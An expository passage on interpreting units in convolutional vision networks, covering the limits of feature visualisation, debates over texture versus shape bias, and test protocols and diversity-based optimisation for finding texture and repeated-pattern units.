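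A high score would not prove that a visualisation is accurate. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic picture of cows on grass would score highly but mislead the investigator about what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations display unrelated pictures while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

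### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation could guarantee correct predictions. They treat a unit as a function that turns an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, into a response from 0 to 1. A perfect visualisation shows the images that produce the lowest and highest responses, along with the values of those responses. The investigator may use any rule to predict the response to a new image from this information.

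A rule that always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest responses is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any function *f*, there is another function *f*′ that has the same visualisation and on which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

A one-pixel image is enough to see why. Suppose black gives the lowest response, 0, and white gives the highest, 1. One unit might stay at 0 until mid-grey and then climb steadily to 1, while another climbs to 1 by mid-grey and stays there. The visualisation is the same for both, but at mid-grey one responds with 0 and the other with 1. Any prediction for mid-grey will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Tilting the flat stretches slightly would make each extreme unique and hardly change the gap.)

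Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What the investigator knows about *f* | Can any rule guarantee an accurate prediction? | Can any rule guarantee whether a response is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as pixels brighten | No | No |
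| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low enough |
| It is linear, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for linear functions depends on how the image is constrained. The best image for the two-pixel unit with weights 3 and 4 was a scaled copy of those weights because the image had a fixed length. If each pixel can instead take any value from 0 to 1, the best image is plain white, and a unit with weights 4 and 3 has the same best image and the same highest response. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could make linear units predictable. The constraints that investigators add to get clearer pictures might therefore also make the pictures more informative, at least for very simple units.

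The theorem rules out trusting a visualisation of an otherwise unknown unit on principle, but it does not show that visualisations usually mislead. It is a worst-case result that measures the largest error over all possible images, most of which look like noise. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces the misleading functions, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. The theorem is consistent with the 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, because a person's guesses can suit the units that training happens to produce. The argument also applies to top photographs, so it gives no reason to prefer them to synthesised images.

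If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should do better on units that behave more linearly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in InceptionV1, using the human scores from the 2023 experiment. They ran the optimiser starting from each unit's top 20 photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to have higher human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. But the scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with how far the whole search strayed from a straight line. Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it only weakly supports the idea.

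### Causal evidence from an optimised image

The researchers who studied InceptionV1's curve channels defended feature visualisation on other grounds. The search starts from noise, so any curves in the finished image are there because adding them raised the channel's activation. A photograph cannot provide this evidence, because its curves come with everything else in the scene. The researchers also interpreted the synthetic images together with their drawn arcs and sampled photographs.

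A synthesised image that strongly activates a channel shows that the whole image is sufficient to do so in that network. For the curve channels, such images also led to the correct prediction that bare arcs made without an optimiser would excite them strongly. But some details in an image may come from the penalties or random shifts used during optimisation, and the image alone does not reveal which parts the channel needs. An investigator can find out by removing parts of the image and measuring the response again.

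Olah and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2017, that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". The evidence is against this as a general description of what people learn from the images. In the occlusion experiment, synthetic images were no better than other photographs at helping people identify the important part of a photograph. Also, a pattern that is sufficient to activate a channel isn't necessarily the one that activates it in photographs. For example, a channel might respond to both curves and fur, while the optimiser finds only the curves.

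The two sides differ less in practice than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a conclusion, and always alongside other methods such as dataset photographs. The curve researchers worked in much the same way. The drawn arcs and photographs would support their conclusion that the channels detect curves even without the synthetic images, but a channel known only from its synthetic image has had no comparable test.

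## Why a single stimulus can miss texture and repeated-pattern units

Single-stimulus probes judge a unit by its response to one isolated item or by the one image that activates it most. A bare arc was enough to excite InceptionV1's curve channels, but a unit that responds to a repeated pattern is harder to identify, because it may not respond to a single element of the pattern. An optimiser may also return just one of many images to which the unit responds almost equally well.

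### Three invented units

Three invented units make these mistakes easy to calculate. Each takes input from a 3 × 3 grid of positions. The input *a*ᵢ is 1 if position *i* contains an element, such as a dot or a short line, and 0 otherwise.

- The summing unit's response is max(0, sum of all nine *a*ᵢ − 3).
- The isolated-element unit's response is max(0, centre − 0.25 × sum of its eight neighbours).
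- The pooling unit's response is the largest *a*ᵢ.

| Stimulus | Summing unit | Isolated-element unit | Pooling unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One element in the centre | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Elements in all nine positions | 6 | 0 | 1 |

An investigator who shows only the central element will think the summing unit is dead and will be unable to tell the pooling unit from the isolated-element unit. Moving the element around the grid doesn't help, because the summing unit's response is 0 at every position. Yet the summing unit responds to more arrangements than any unit except the pooling unit. Of the 512 ways to fill or leave empty the nine positions, 382 activate the summing unit and only 93 activate the isolated-element unit.

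Reading the summing unit before the ReLU helps a little, because it shows that one element raises the value from −3 for a blank grid to −2. But the central element also raises the other two units by 1, so the three are indistinguishable. Showing only the full grid is no better, because the isolated-element unit then appears dead.

Optimisation works better for the summing unit, because only the full grid maximises its response. It is less informative about the pooling unit, which responds equally to all 511 patterns with at least one element. The gradient of a maximum passes only through the largest input, so the search strengthens whichever element was strongest in the starting noise. If that element is in the centre and a penalty removes the others, the final image matches the one for the isolated-element unit.

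Trained networks contain units that behave like the isolated-element unit. Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, synthesised the surroundings that most suppressed or excited units in convolutional networks. A unit's response to a pattern in the centre fell when the surroundings resembled that pattern, as happens in neurons of the primary visual cortex. In some units, especially in late layers, changing the central pattern also changed which surroundings suppressed the response most, so the suppression in those units depends on similarity rather than on one fixed pattern. An untrained network did not show this effect. Filling such a unit's receptive field with its preferred pattern is the wrong test, because the surrounding copies suppress the response to the central one.

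The summing unit may have counterparts among the AlexNet units that gave no response to any of Pospisil and colleagues' shapes.

### One peak and many good images

A strong response to a single test image can mislead an investigator about a unit's invariance. Suppose two units respond to stripes of the same width and orientation, and φ is the stripes' offset from the phase that produces the strongest response. One unit behaves like a simple cell, with a response of max(0, cos φ), and the other like a complex cell, with a response of 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ.

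Both responses reach their maximum of 1 at φ = 0. The complex cell's response never falls below 0.8, whereas the simple cell's exceeds 0.8 only within about 37 degrees of the best phase, or a fifth of all phases. Gradient ascent from any point on either slope leads to the same image, so the image doesn't show how steep the slope was.

Cadena and colleagues simulated a complex cell that pooled several simple cells, and four of six optimisation runs on it arrived at the same image. Slight unevenness in the simple cells' weights and preferred phases gave the complex cell a single best phase. The energy model lacks this unevenness, so runs that start from different noise can end at different phases. Repeating the search can therefore reveal perfect invariance but miss approximate invariance, which Cadena and colleagues consider more likely in practice. When they rewarded differences between the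 images and accepted a modest loss of activation, the phases spread evenly over the whole cycle.

*Feature Visualization* gives a similar example from a real network. The optimised image for channel 143 of InceptionV1's mixed4a layer resembles the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and edges that curve downwards. Optimising several images together, with a reward for differences between them, produced some without eyes and one with edges that curve upwards. The researchers concluded that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the channel broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

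Rewarding differences between the images can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, which an investigator could mistake for part of what the unit detects. In this case the spoon is the better evidence, because it activated the channel even though the image contained no dog.

### Mistaking a shape unit for a texture unit

Maximising a whole channel can cause the opposite mistake, making a unit that detects isolated elements look like a texture unit. Consider a channel with one such unit centred on every position of a large grid. If elements fill the grid, every unit away from the edges gives a response of 0. If elements sit at every second position in each direction, a quarter of the units respond with 1 and the rest with 0. The average response is then 0.25, and no arrangement gives a higher one. The best image for the channel is therefore a regular array of elements, which most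 people would call a texture. But if the array moves by one position, the response of a unit that was centred on an element falls from 1 to 0.

The tolerance to position here comes from the objective, which counts a response anywhere in the channel equally. Cadena and colleagues found that this tolerance can hide what a unit in VGG-19 detects. When they maximised the unit alone, the resulting image had a circular pattern in the upper right of the unit's receptive field, with rays pointing to the lower left. They then optimised a larger image so that every crop of it activated the unit as strongly as possible, which has much the same effect as maximising the channel. This image looked like a field of oriented edges, without the circular pattern.

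Readers could make this error with many published pictures of InceptionV1. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes layer mixed3a as showing "some quite interesting textures", and notes that each picture tiles the pattern that a unit with a small receptive field responds to. Researchers who later studied the layer in more detail found detectors for curves, small circles and triangles. The layer also has texture units, but a tiled picture cannot show which channels they are. The appendix suggests trying the single-unit objective in mixed4c, where the images become more complex, but anyone interested in invariance needs it from several layers earlier.

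### Repeated patterns in InceptionV1

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1", which catalogues the network's first five convolutional layers, also describes units that prefer a repeated pattern to a single element. In the third layer, conv2d2, "concentric curve" units respond best to several nested arcs with the same orientation and increasing radii. Because a single arc is part of this pattern, it may excite the unit enough to produce a clean tuning curve for orientation. An investigator who tested only single arcs could then mistake the unit for an ordinary curve detector and miss its stronger response to several arcs. The paper suggests that these units help later curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii, which is plausible because arcs of different sizes can each match part of the nested set.

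The same layer contains units for hatching and for fine and coarse textures, and a few that respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field. In the next layer, mixed3a, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a family of units that respond where fine detail meets coarse. Neither a patch of uniform texture nor a plain white shape contains that boundary. The researchers optimised several images at once for these units and rewarded differences between the images, but the contrast between fine and coarse remained in every one. They took this as a sign that the units have no other preferred pattern. This is reasonable evidence about strong responses, but a search for high activation would be much less likely to find a second pattern that excites the unit only weakly.

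InceptionV1's line and curve detectors may work more like the isolated-element unit. The curve researchers suggested that lines parallel to the preferred line weakly inhibit these detectors, which would help distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture. The effect of a full grid depends heavily on the strength of this inhibition. In the invented unit, each neighbour subtracts 0.25, and a full grid reduces the response to zero. If each neighbour subtracted only 0.05, the full grid would still produce a response of 0.6.

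The suggestion is tentative, and was one of several possible explanations for "combing", these channels' tendency to also respond to short lines at right angles to the main curve. Other explanations were that wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim, or that the short lines help the network detect fur. Showing a channel one arc and then a set of nested arcs would help distinguish a curve detector with this kind of inhibition from a concentric-curve unit. The extra arcs should weaken the curve detector's response and strengthen the concentric-curve unit's.

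### Texture against shape in whole networks

Finding a few such units does not show how common they are. The best-known evidence about texture in convolutional networks concerns their final classifications, which are easier to test than thousands of separate units. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another using style transfer, an optimisation method that gives one picture the surface patterns of a second. ResNet-50's top classification for a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%.

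Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images in 16 categories by combining the shapes in 160 photographs of objects with the textures in 48 others. All four networks tested had classified every original photograph correctly. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Among these, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for InceptionV1, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

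Training seems to cause much of the difference. Training the ResNet-50 architecture on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its shape share from 22% to 81%. Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make a network use an object's outline. A modified ResNet-50 with receptive fields only 9 pixels wide still had the correct class among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary photographs, compared with 10% when it was trained and tested on repainted photographs.

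Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture even though a single bottle has a shape. Their texture photographs of manufactured objects include many such crowds, so a network that gives a "texture" answer may have responded to an individual object rather than to a surface.

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the object's outline appears only once. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports two tests of whether this matters. One replaced the background with white and gradually restored it. The other varied the object's size against a blank background. Doubling an object's size doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its textured area. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily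 as the background was restored and as the object grew. The percentages from the original experiment therefore depend partly on how much texture the images contained. We would expect this effect in a network that adds up evidence over many positions, as the summing unit does.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise the same objection about the background and three more. The transferred textures also contain colours and fragments of outline. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. And a network might follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without depending on that cue in ordinary photographs.

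Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 images for each of 16 categories, choosing most of them because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. They cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. A bilateral filter smoothed away texture but kept strong edges, and a greyscale conversion removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

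| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. The claim about training is well supported, since the two ResNet-50s have the same architecture and differ by 34 percentage points when local shape is disrupted. The claim about local shape depends on whether the treatments are comparable. By the researchers' own measures, shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left about 18% of the shape information, while a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture. Some of the gap between 27.6 and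 79.5 may come from shuffling removing more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

The meaning of "local shape" is also uncertain. In an image 224 pixels wide, each of the smaller tiles is about 37 pixels across. Shuffling them breaks up a dog's ear, but also broad stripes and large spots, and it adds straight edges where the tiles meet. The treatment is meant to preserve texture, yet it would remove the stimulus for a unit that responds to a pattern of large elements. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no treatment completely isolates one cue and each may add artefacts.

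The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues compared texture with the global shape of an object, and in the suppression test the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83.2% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle broke up that shape. Neither result suggests that such a network depends heavily on complete outlines. The remaining dispute is over how much of what the network does rely on should be called texture.

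Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both methods. A shape share of 80% could come from a network that recognises the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20%, or from one that recognises them in only 8% and 2%. Actual recognition rates are closer to the lower pair. When Kim and colleagues allowed answers from the full list of ImageNet classes, convolutional networks on average recognised the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. They also argue that the suppression test does not fully account for low-level texture.

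One study tested convolutional networks on separate shape and texture images from 20 categories. People checked that each image was recognisable. The networks averaged 46% on shape and 63% on texture, which shows that they can use either cue without the other. Because the shapes came from ten categories, such as clocks, and the textures from ten others, such as strawberries, the scores cannot show which cue would prevail for an object that has both.

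### A network's reliance and a unit's selectivity

Even an agreed figure for a network's texture bias would not give its proportion of texture units, because a network can rely on repeated patterns without having any such units. Suppose each unit in a channel responds best to a single isolated element, and a class score adds up the channel over all positions. If one element gives a score of 1, then 25 well-separated elements give 25, so the class responds to the texture even though none of these units is a texture unit.

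Texture can also be present in combinations of channels. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) uses Gram matrices to study such combinations. Each entry of a Gram matrix is the product of two channels' activations at each position, summed over all positions. If both channels have activations of 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions, the entry is 2. If the second channel has 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the entry is 0, although each channel's average is unchanged. The matrix therefore records which features occur together, which someone examining the channels one at a time could miss.

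De Paolis and colleagues grouped 5,640 texture images by their Gram matrices and compared the groups with 47 categories that people had assigned, such as "striped" and "woven". Identifying a category exactly takes about 5.5 bits of information, and the best groupings from 13 convolutional networks provided at most about 2.7. Gram matrices therefore carry a good deal of information about texture, but far from all of what people perceive.

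Conversely, a network may use a texture-selective unit to find shapes. In InceptionV1, the units that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail feed into boundary detectors in mixed3b. When a sharp animal stands in front of a blurred background, detail changes from fine to coarse along its outline. Smoothing away the fine detail could therefore weaken the network's evidence about the outline, and a suppression test would count the loss as reliance on texture. For the same reason, we can infer very little about how many of InceptionV1's channels are texture units from the fact that 68.8% of its cue-conflict answers matched the texture.

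### How many units do single stimuli miss?

No one appears to have published a count of the units that single-stimulus probes miss, for any network. The share of AlexNet units that did not respond to drawn shapes is a poor substitute because it may include units that needed a colour to respond, and it leaves out texture units that respond weakly to a single shape.

Network Dissection's automatic labels also cannot show whether a channel needs a whole repeated pattern, because they come from photographs, which seldom contain one stripe or one dot alone. MIT CSAIL lists these labels for 384 channels in the third convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes. Only 101 channels reached the cut-off of 0.04, and many of the channels just below it have a texture such as "striped", "dotted", "chequered" or "meshed" as their best match.

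Cadena and colleagues came closest to counting texture units. They scored each unit in several layers of VGG-19 on phase invariance, or how little its response changed when they shifted its preferred texture. They described texture and shape units as two ends of a range and set no cutoff score for texture units, so their charts do not give a total. They also found far less phase invariance in the early layers of ResNet-50, so a total for one network could be badly wrong for another, even if both were trained on the same photographs.

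## Tests that reveal texture and repeated-pattern selectivity

Physiologists met the same difficulty in monkeys. In 1992, von der Heydt and colleagues described neurons in V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, that responded strongly to gratings but only weakly to a single bar or edge, so tests with single bars alone would have revealed very little about them. They estimated that these "grating cells" made up about 4% of the cells in V1 and 1.6% of those in V2. The cells were highly selective for orientation, and their responses depended on how many stripes the grating contained.

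An investigator can look for similar units in a network by varying one property of a repeated pattern at a time. If nobody knows which pattern to try, an optimiser can search for diverse images that all activate a given unit.

### A protocol for repeated patterns

The test needs an element to repeat, such as a dot, a short line or a single stripe. The photographs that activate the unit most can suggest one. The investigator picks a unit near the centre of its channel, records its response to a blank image, and takes readings both before and after the ReLU. There are six steps:

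1. Show one element alone at each position in the receptive field.
2. Add elements at a fixed spacing until the pattern fills the receptive field.
3. Repeat step 2, but divide each element's contrast by the number of elements, so that the total contrast stays the same.
4. Vary the spacing and the area covered in separate comparisons.
5. Slide the pattern through a full cycle behind a stationary window, so that its phase changes but its area does not.
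6. Compare the regular pattern with jittered and scrambled versions.

The first three steps show whether the unit simply adds up its input. The invented summing unit does, and its output is the number of elements minus 3, or zero if that is negative.

| Elements | Full contrast, before the ReLU | Full contrast, after the ReLU | Total contrast fixed, before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
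| 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | −2 |

The unit simply sums its inputs and then applies a threshold. Before the ReLU, each element adds exactly 1, and spreading the same total contrast over more elements changes nothing. After the ReLU, the unit seems to need a group of elements because it responds strongly to nine and not at all to three. Claiming anything more than summation and a threshold requires a pattern that raises the value before the ReLU by more than the sum of its elements' separate effects.

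Many studies instead hold root-mean-square contrast fixed by dividing each element's contrast by the square root of the number of elements. This control is weaker because nine elements at a third of full contrast still give the summing unit three times as much input as one element at full contrast. In step 3, however, nine very faint elements may each fall below a threshold in an earlier layer, so a drop in the response doesn't prove that the elements inhibit one another.

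Step 4 needs several comparisons because the number of stripes, their spacing and the area they cover are linked. Three gratings are enough to separate these factors in a simple case: six stripes spaced 8 pixels apart, three stripes spaced 8 pixels apart, and three stripes spaced 16 pixels apart. The first and third cover 48 pixels, and the second covers 24.

| What the unit depends on | Six stripes, 8 pixels apart | Three stripes, 8 pixels apart | Three stripes, 16 pixels apart |
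|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stripes | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Area covered | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| A spacing of 8 pixels | Strong | Strong | Weak |

The spacings should be close together, because each grating cell gave at least half its peak response over a range of only 0.4 to 1.4 octaves, where an octave is a doubling. For the most selective cells, the widest spacing in that range was about 1.3 times the narrowest, so a test that doubled the spacing at each step could miss the range.

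Physiologists use the phase test in step 5 to identify simple cells. *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells* reports that many simple cells in the cat's visual cortex have two "null" phases, half a cycle apart, at which a stationary grating whose contrast varies over time produces no response. A cell that sums light and dark linearly should behave this way. A few simple cells had no null phases, so a cell without them is not necessarily complex. For a network unit, it is safer to report the whole phase curve, or at least the ratio of its lowest value to its highest.

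The comparison in step 6 depends on how the experimenter disrupts the pattern. Jittering moves each element a random distance but preserves its shape, so it tests whether the spacing must be regular. Phase scrambling keeps the contrast of every wave in the image but randomises the waves' phases. Each wave in a regular pattern completes a whole number of cycles per period, so the scrambled image still repeats at the same spacing, but the elements lose their shape. If the pattern is a smooth grating, which contains only one wave, scrambling just shifts it sideways.

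| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| One element works as well as the full pattern, wherever it appears | The unit pools over positions and doesn't need repetition |
| One element works, but adding neighbours lowers the response | The unit prefers isolated elements |
| Before the ReLU, the effect of the pattern equals the summed effects of its elements | Simple summation |
| The pattern exceeds that sum, and jittering lowers the response | The unit is selective for regular repetition |
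| Jittering has little effect, but phase scrambling lowers the response | The unit needs the element's shape but not regular spacing, as a fur detector might |
| Neither has much effect | The unit responds to waves of a certain width and orientation |
| The response rises and falls as the pattern slides | The unit needs elements in particular places |

More than one row can apply to the same unit. For example, the simple summing unit can also be a texture unit, because it responds to any arrangement of four or more elements and so tolerates changes in their position.

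### Synthetic textures and matched noise

Dots and stripes may not activate a unit that responds to bark or fur. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge generated more natural stimuli. They ran a photograph of a texture through VGG-19 and computed the Gram matrices of several layers, which record which channels are active together. They then optimised a noise image until its Gram matrices matched those of the photograph. Because a Gram matrix sums over positions, the new image contains similar elements in different places, and starting from different noise produces another sample of the same texture. A texture unit should respond about equally to all the samples.

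It is better to make these images with a network other than the one being tested. The diagonal of a Gram matrix contains each channel's squared activations, summed over the image. Matching this diagonal in the tested layer makes every sample drive each channel about equally overall, so some of the apparent tolerance would come from how the images were made.

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, used an older synthesis method that doesn't depend on a trained classifier. They showed a variant of AlexNet 15 samples of each of 15 textures, along with phase-scrambled noise made from the same images. Their modulation index is

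(*r*_texture − *r*_noise) / (*r*_texture + *r*_noise)

so responses of 6 to a texture and 4 to its noise give 0.2. The average index was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second, where a value of 0.18 corresponds to a response about 44% stronger for texture than for noise. With random weights in both layers, the second layer's average fell to 0.01, so training produced nearly all of the preference.

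For each unit, Laskar and colleagues also divided the variance in responses between textures by the variance between samples of the same texture. The typical ratio was 0.18 in the first layer and 0.29 in the second, so even in the second layer, a typical unit's response varied much more between samples of one texture than between textures. These units preferred texture to noise on average, but most units' responses also depended strongly on where the elements fell, which the modulation index alone would not reveal.

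In *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a texture preference index that can be used to screen many units. It has the same form, but replaces *r*_texture with the average response to textures and *r*_noise with the average response to drawn shapes. They scaled each stimulus to the receptive field, which makes the comparison fairer, but averaged only the responses above zero. A unit might respond with 9 to one texture in ten, 0 to the other nine, and 3 to every shape. Leaving out the zeros gives an index of 0.5, which suggests a preference for texture. Including them lowers the average for textures to 0.9 and the index to −0.54. Both values are informative, so reports should also include the share of textures that activate the unit.

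### Searching for a set of different images

All these tests require someone to choose the patterns. Cadena and colleagues removed most of that choice by optimising several images together. The optimiser looks for the set *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with the largest value of

Σ *y*(*x*ᵢ) + α Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ) + λ min *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The first term adds up the unit's activations *y*. The second favours images that are probable under PixelCNN++, a model trained on small photographs to predict each pixel from its neighbours. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, multiplied by a weight λ.

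Cadena and colleagues used six images for each unit, each the size of the unit's receptive field and initialized with white noise. They fixed the norm of every image, a measure of its overall contrast, at half the average for photographic patches of that size. They set α to 0.0005 after looking at the results of a trial run. They measured the distance between two images by comparing activations in the preceding convolutional layer position by position, so moving a pattern counts as a difference.

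The third term uses the smallest distance because the average can be large even when some images are duplicates. For example, suppose a unit responds to an edge anywhere between positions 0 and 1. Placing three images at each end gives an average distance between pairs of 0.6, while spacing all six evenly gives only 0.47. Maximising the average would therefore produce the two clumps and leave the middle of the range empty. The smallest distance is 0 for the clumps and 0.2 for the even spacing, so maximising it spreads the images across the range.

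Cadena and colleagues make this argument with the energy model of a complex cell, which responds equally at every phase. They say that maximising the average distance between images would favour two clumps half a cycle apart. If distance is the difference in phase, six images split evenly between two such clumps tie with six evenly spaced ones, at an average of 108 degrees. The tie is still a problem, because maximising the average would not favour the evenly spaced set.

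If λ is too small, the images hardly differ, and if it is too large, the set includes images that barely activate the unit. Cadena and colleagues tried 11 values, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48. For each unit, they kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of its value at λ = 0. If the search with λ = 0 gives an average activation of 10, the diverse images must average more than 9. One image can still fall well below that level. Five activations of 9.6 and one of 6.5 would pass, so an investigator should report the lowest activation too.

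They chose a 90% threshold after inspecting the images and the trade-off curves for VGG-19. For their simulated complex cell, they used 80%, because its response doesn't fall below that level at any phase. The threshold is a judgement about how much loss of activation still counts as invariance. Repeating the search at two or three thresholds would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

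In layer conv3_1 of VGG-19, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images 2- to 100-fold while reducing activation by no more than 10%. All 256 units in the layer allowed more diversity than units in a copy with random weights. The 100-fold figure is hard to interpret because the ratio can be huge when the ordinary search returns nearly identical images. For example, a 100-fold increase from 0.01 to 1 and a twofold increase from 0.5 to 1 produce equally varied sets.

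The images are more informative. One conv3_1 unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour. Across its six images, the grid lines varied freely in position and orientation but kept the same scale. Another unit responded to a circular shape that varied in size and colours but stayed in the same place in the lower half of the unit's receptive field.

### Measuring two kinds of invariance

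Images in a diverse set can differ because the whole pattern has moved or because parts of it have shifted slightly. Cadena and colleagues devised a measure for each case.

For the shift-invariance ratio, they optimised an image twice as large as the unit's receptive field so that its crops activate the unit as strongly as possible on average. Each crop fades out towards its edges, keeping about 86% of its contrast halfway from the centre to the edge and 9% at the edge. The ratio is

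average activation of the crops / average activation of the diverse images

A texture unit can score close to 1 because every crop of its preferred texture activates it strongly. A unit that responds only to a circle in one position scores lower, since most crops put the circle somewhere else.

The linear-combination index tests for tolerance to small local shifts. Cadena and colleagues took six diverse images, averaged each of the 15 possible pairs pixel by pixel, restored the original norm, and divided the average activation of the blends by that of the diverse images. Their example is a unit that detects a top-left corner with two complex cells, one for the horizontal edge and one for the vertical. Each edge can move a little without lowering the response. Blending two such corners gives another corner with its edges in slightly different phases, so the unit still responds, whereas blending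 two shifted copies of a grid usually gives a muddled image.

If a unit's average activation is 10 on its diverse images, 9 on its texture crops and 4 on its blends, its two scores are 0.9 and 0.4. These scores are typical of a texture unit. Scores of 0.3 and 0.9 would suggest a shape unit with some local tolerance. A complex cell scores high on both, because blending two sets of stripes with the same width and orientation gives stripes again, unless they are exactly half a cycle apart and cancel.

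A high linear-combination index means little if the images in the set are nearly identical. Blends of six nearly identical images are also nearly identical, so even a simple cell with no tolerance would score about 1.

In VGG-19, units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, especially in the third group of layers. Within that group, the higher layers were less shift-invariant than the lower ones. Cadena and colleagues then tested early layers of ResNet-50 with receptive fields of similar size. The diverse images varied less, and far fewer units were phase-invariant. The crops from the optimised texture looked like the individually optimised images for practically none of the units, but the blends still produced strong responses.

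This is evidence of a real difference between the networks, but part of the difference could come from the search. If the optimiser is worse at finding a good texture for ResNet-50 than for VGG-19, the shift-invariance ratio will be lower for ResNet-50 even when a suitable texture exists. Sliding drawn gratings across the same units' receptive fields would be an independent check. The strong responses to blends are also less surprising when the original images are more alike. Cadena and colleagues suggest that the shortage of phase-invariant units may explain why ResNets work less well than VGG for texture synthesis and style transfer, though they did not test this.

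Olah and colleagues' diversity term, in *Feature Visualization*, is less suited to testing phase invariance. It compares images by their Gram matrices and penalises similarity across all pairs. Two images of the same texture with the elements in different places have nearly the same Gram matrices, so moving the pattern barely reduces the penalty. The term is better at finding different textures or objects that activate a unit. Cadena and colleagues' distance depends on position, so their images spread out over phases.

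Multifaceted feature visualisation, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced in 2016, starts separate searches from different kinds of photographs that activate the unit. This can work well for a polysemantic unit, whose preferred images form separate peaks. But the method does not reward differences between the finished images, so for an approximate complex cell with one best phase, all the searches could end at the same image.

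### Bipartite invariance

Cadena and colleagues also tried their method on a network trained to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1. It found only the familiar simple and complex cells, so they inferred that V1 cells probably have no other major kind of invariance. A similar search in mice did find another major kind.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of V1 neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response and used these models to synthesise images. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons, because they had to show that the images worked on the neurons as well as on the models. Researchers who study artificial networks can skip the modelling step.

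For each neuron, they first found the most exciting image. They then synthesised 20 images that differed as much as possible while each gave at least 85% of that image's predicted response. The search did not reward responses above 85%, so beyond that level it only made the images more different. Like Cadena and colleagues' method, it maximised the smallest distance between any two images, but it compared the images' pixels to measure distance.

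For some neurons, the 20 images were nearly identical, as for a simple cell, and for others they were patches of a single texture. Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. The images showed different crops of a texture in one part and nearly the same pattern in the other. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

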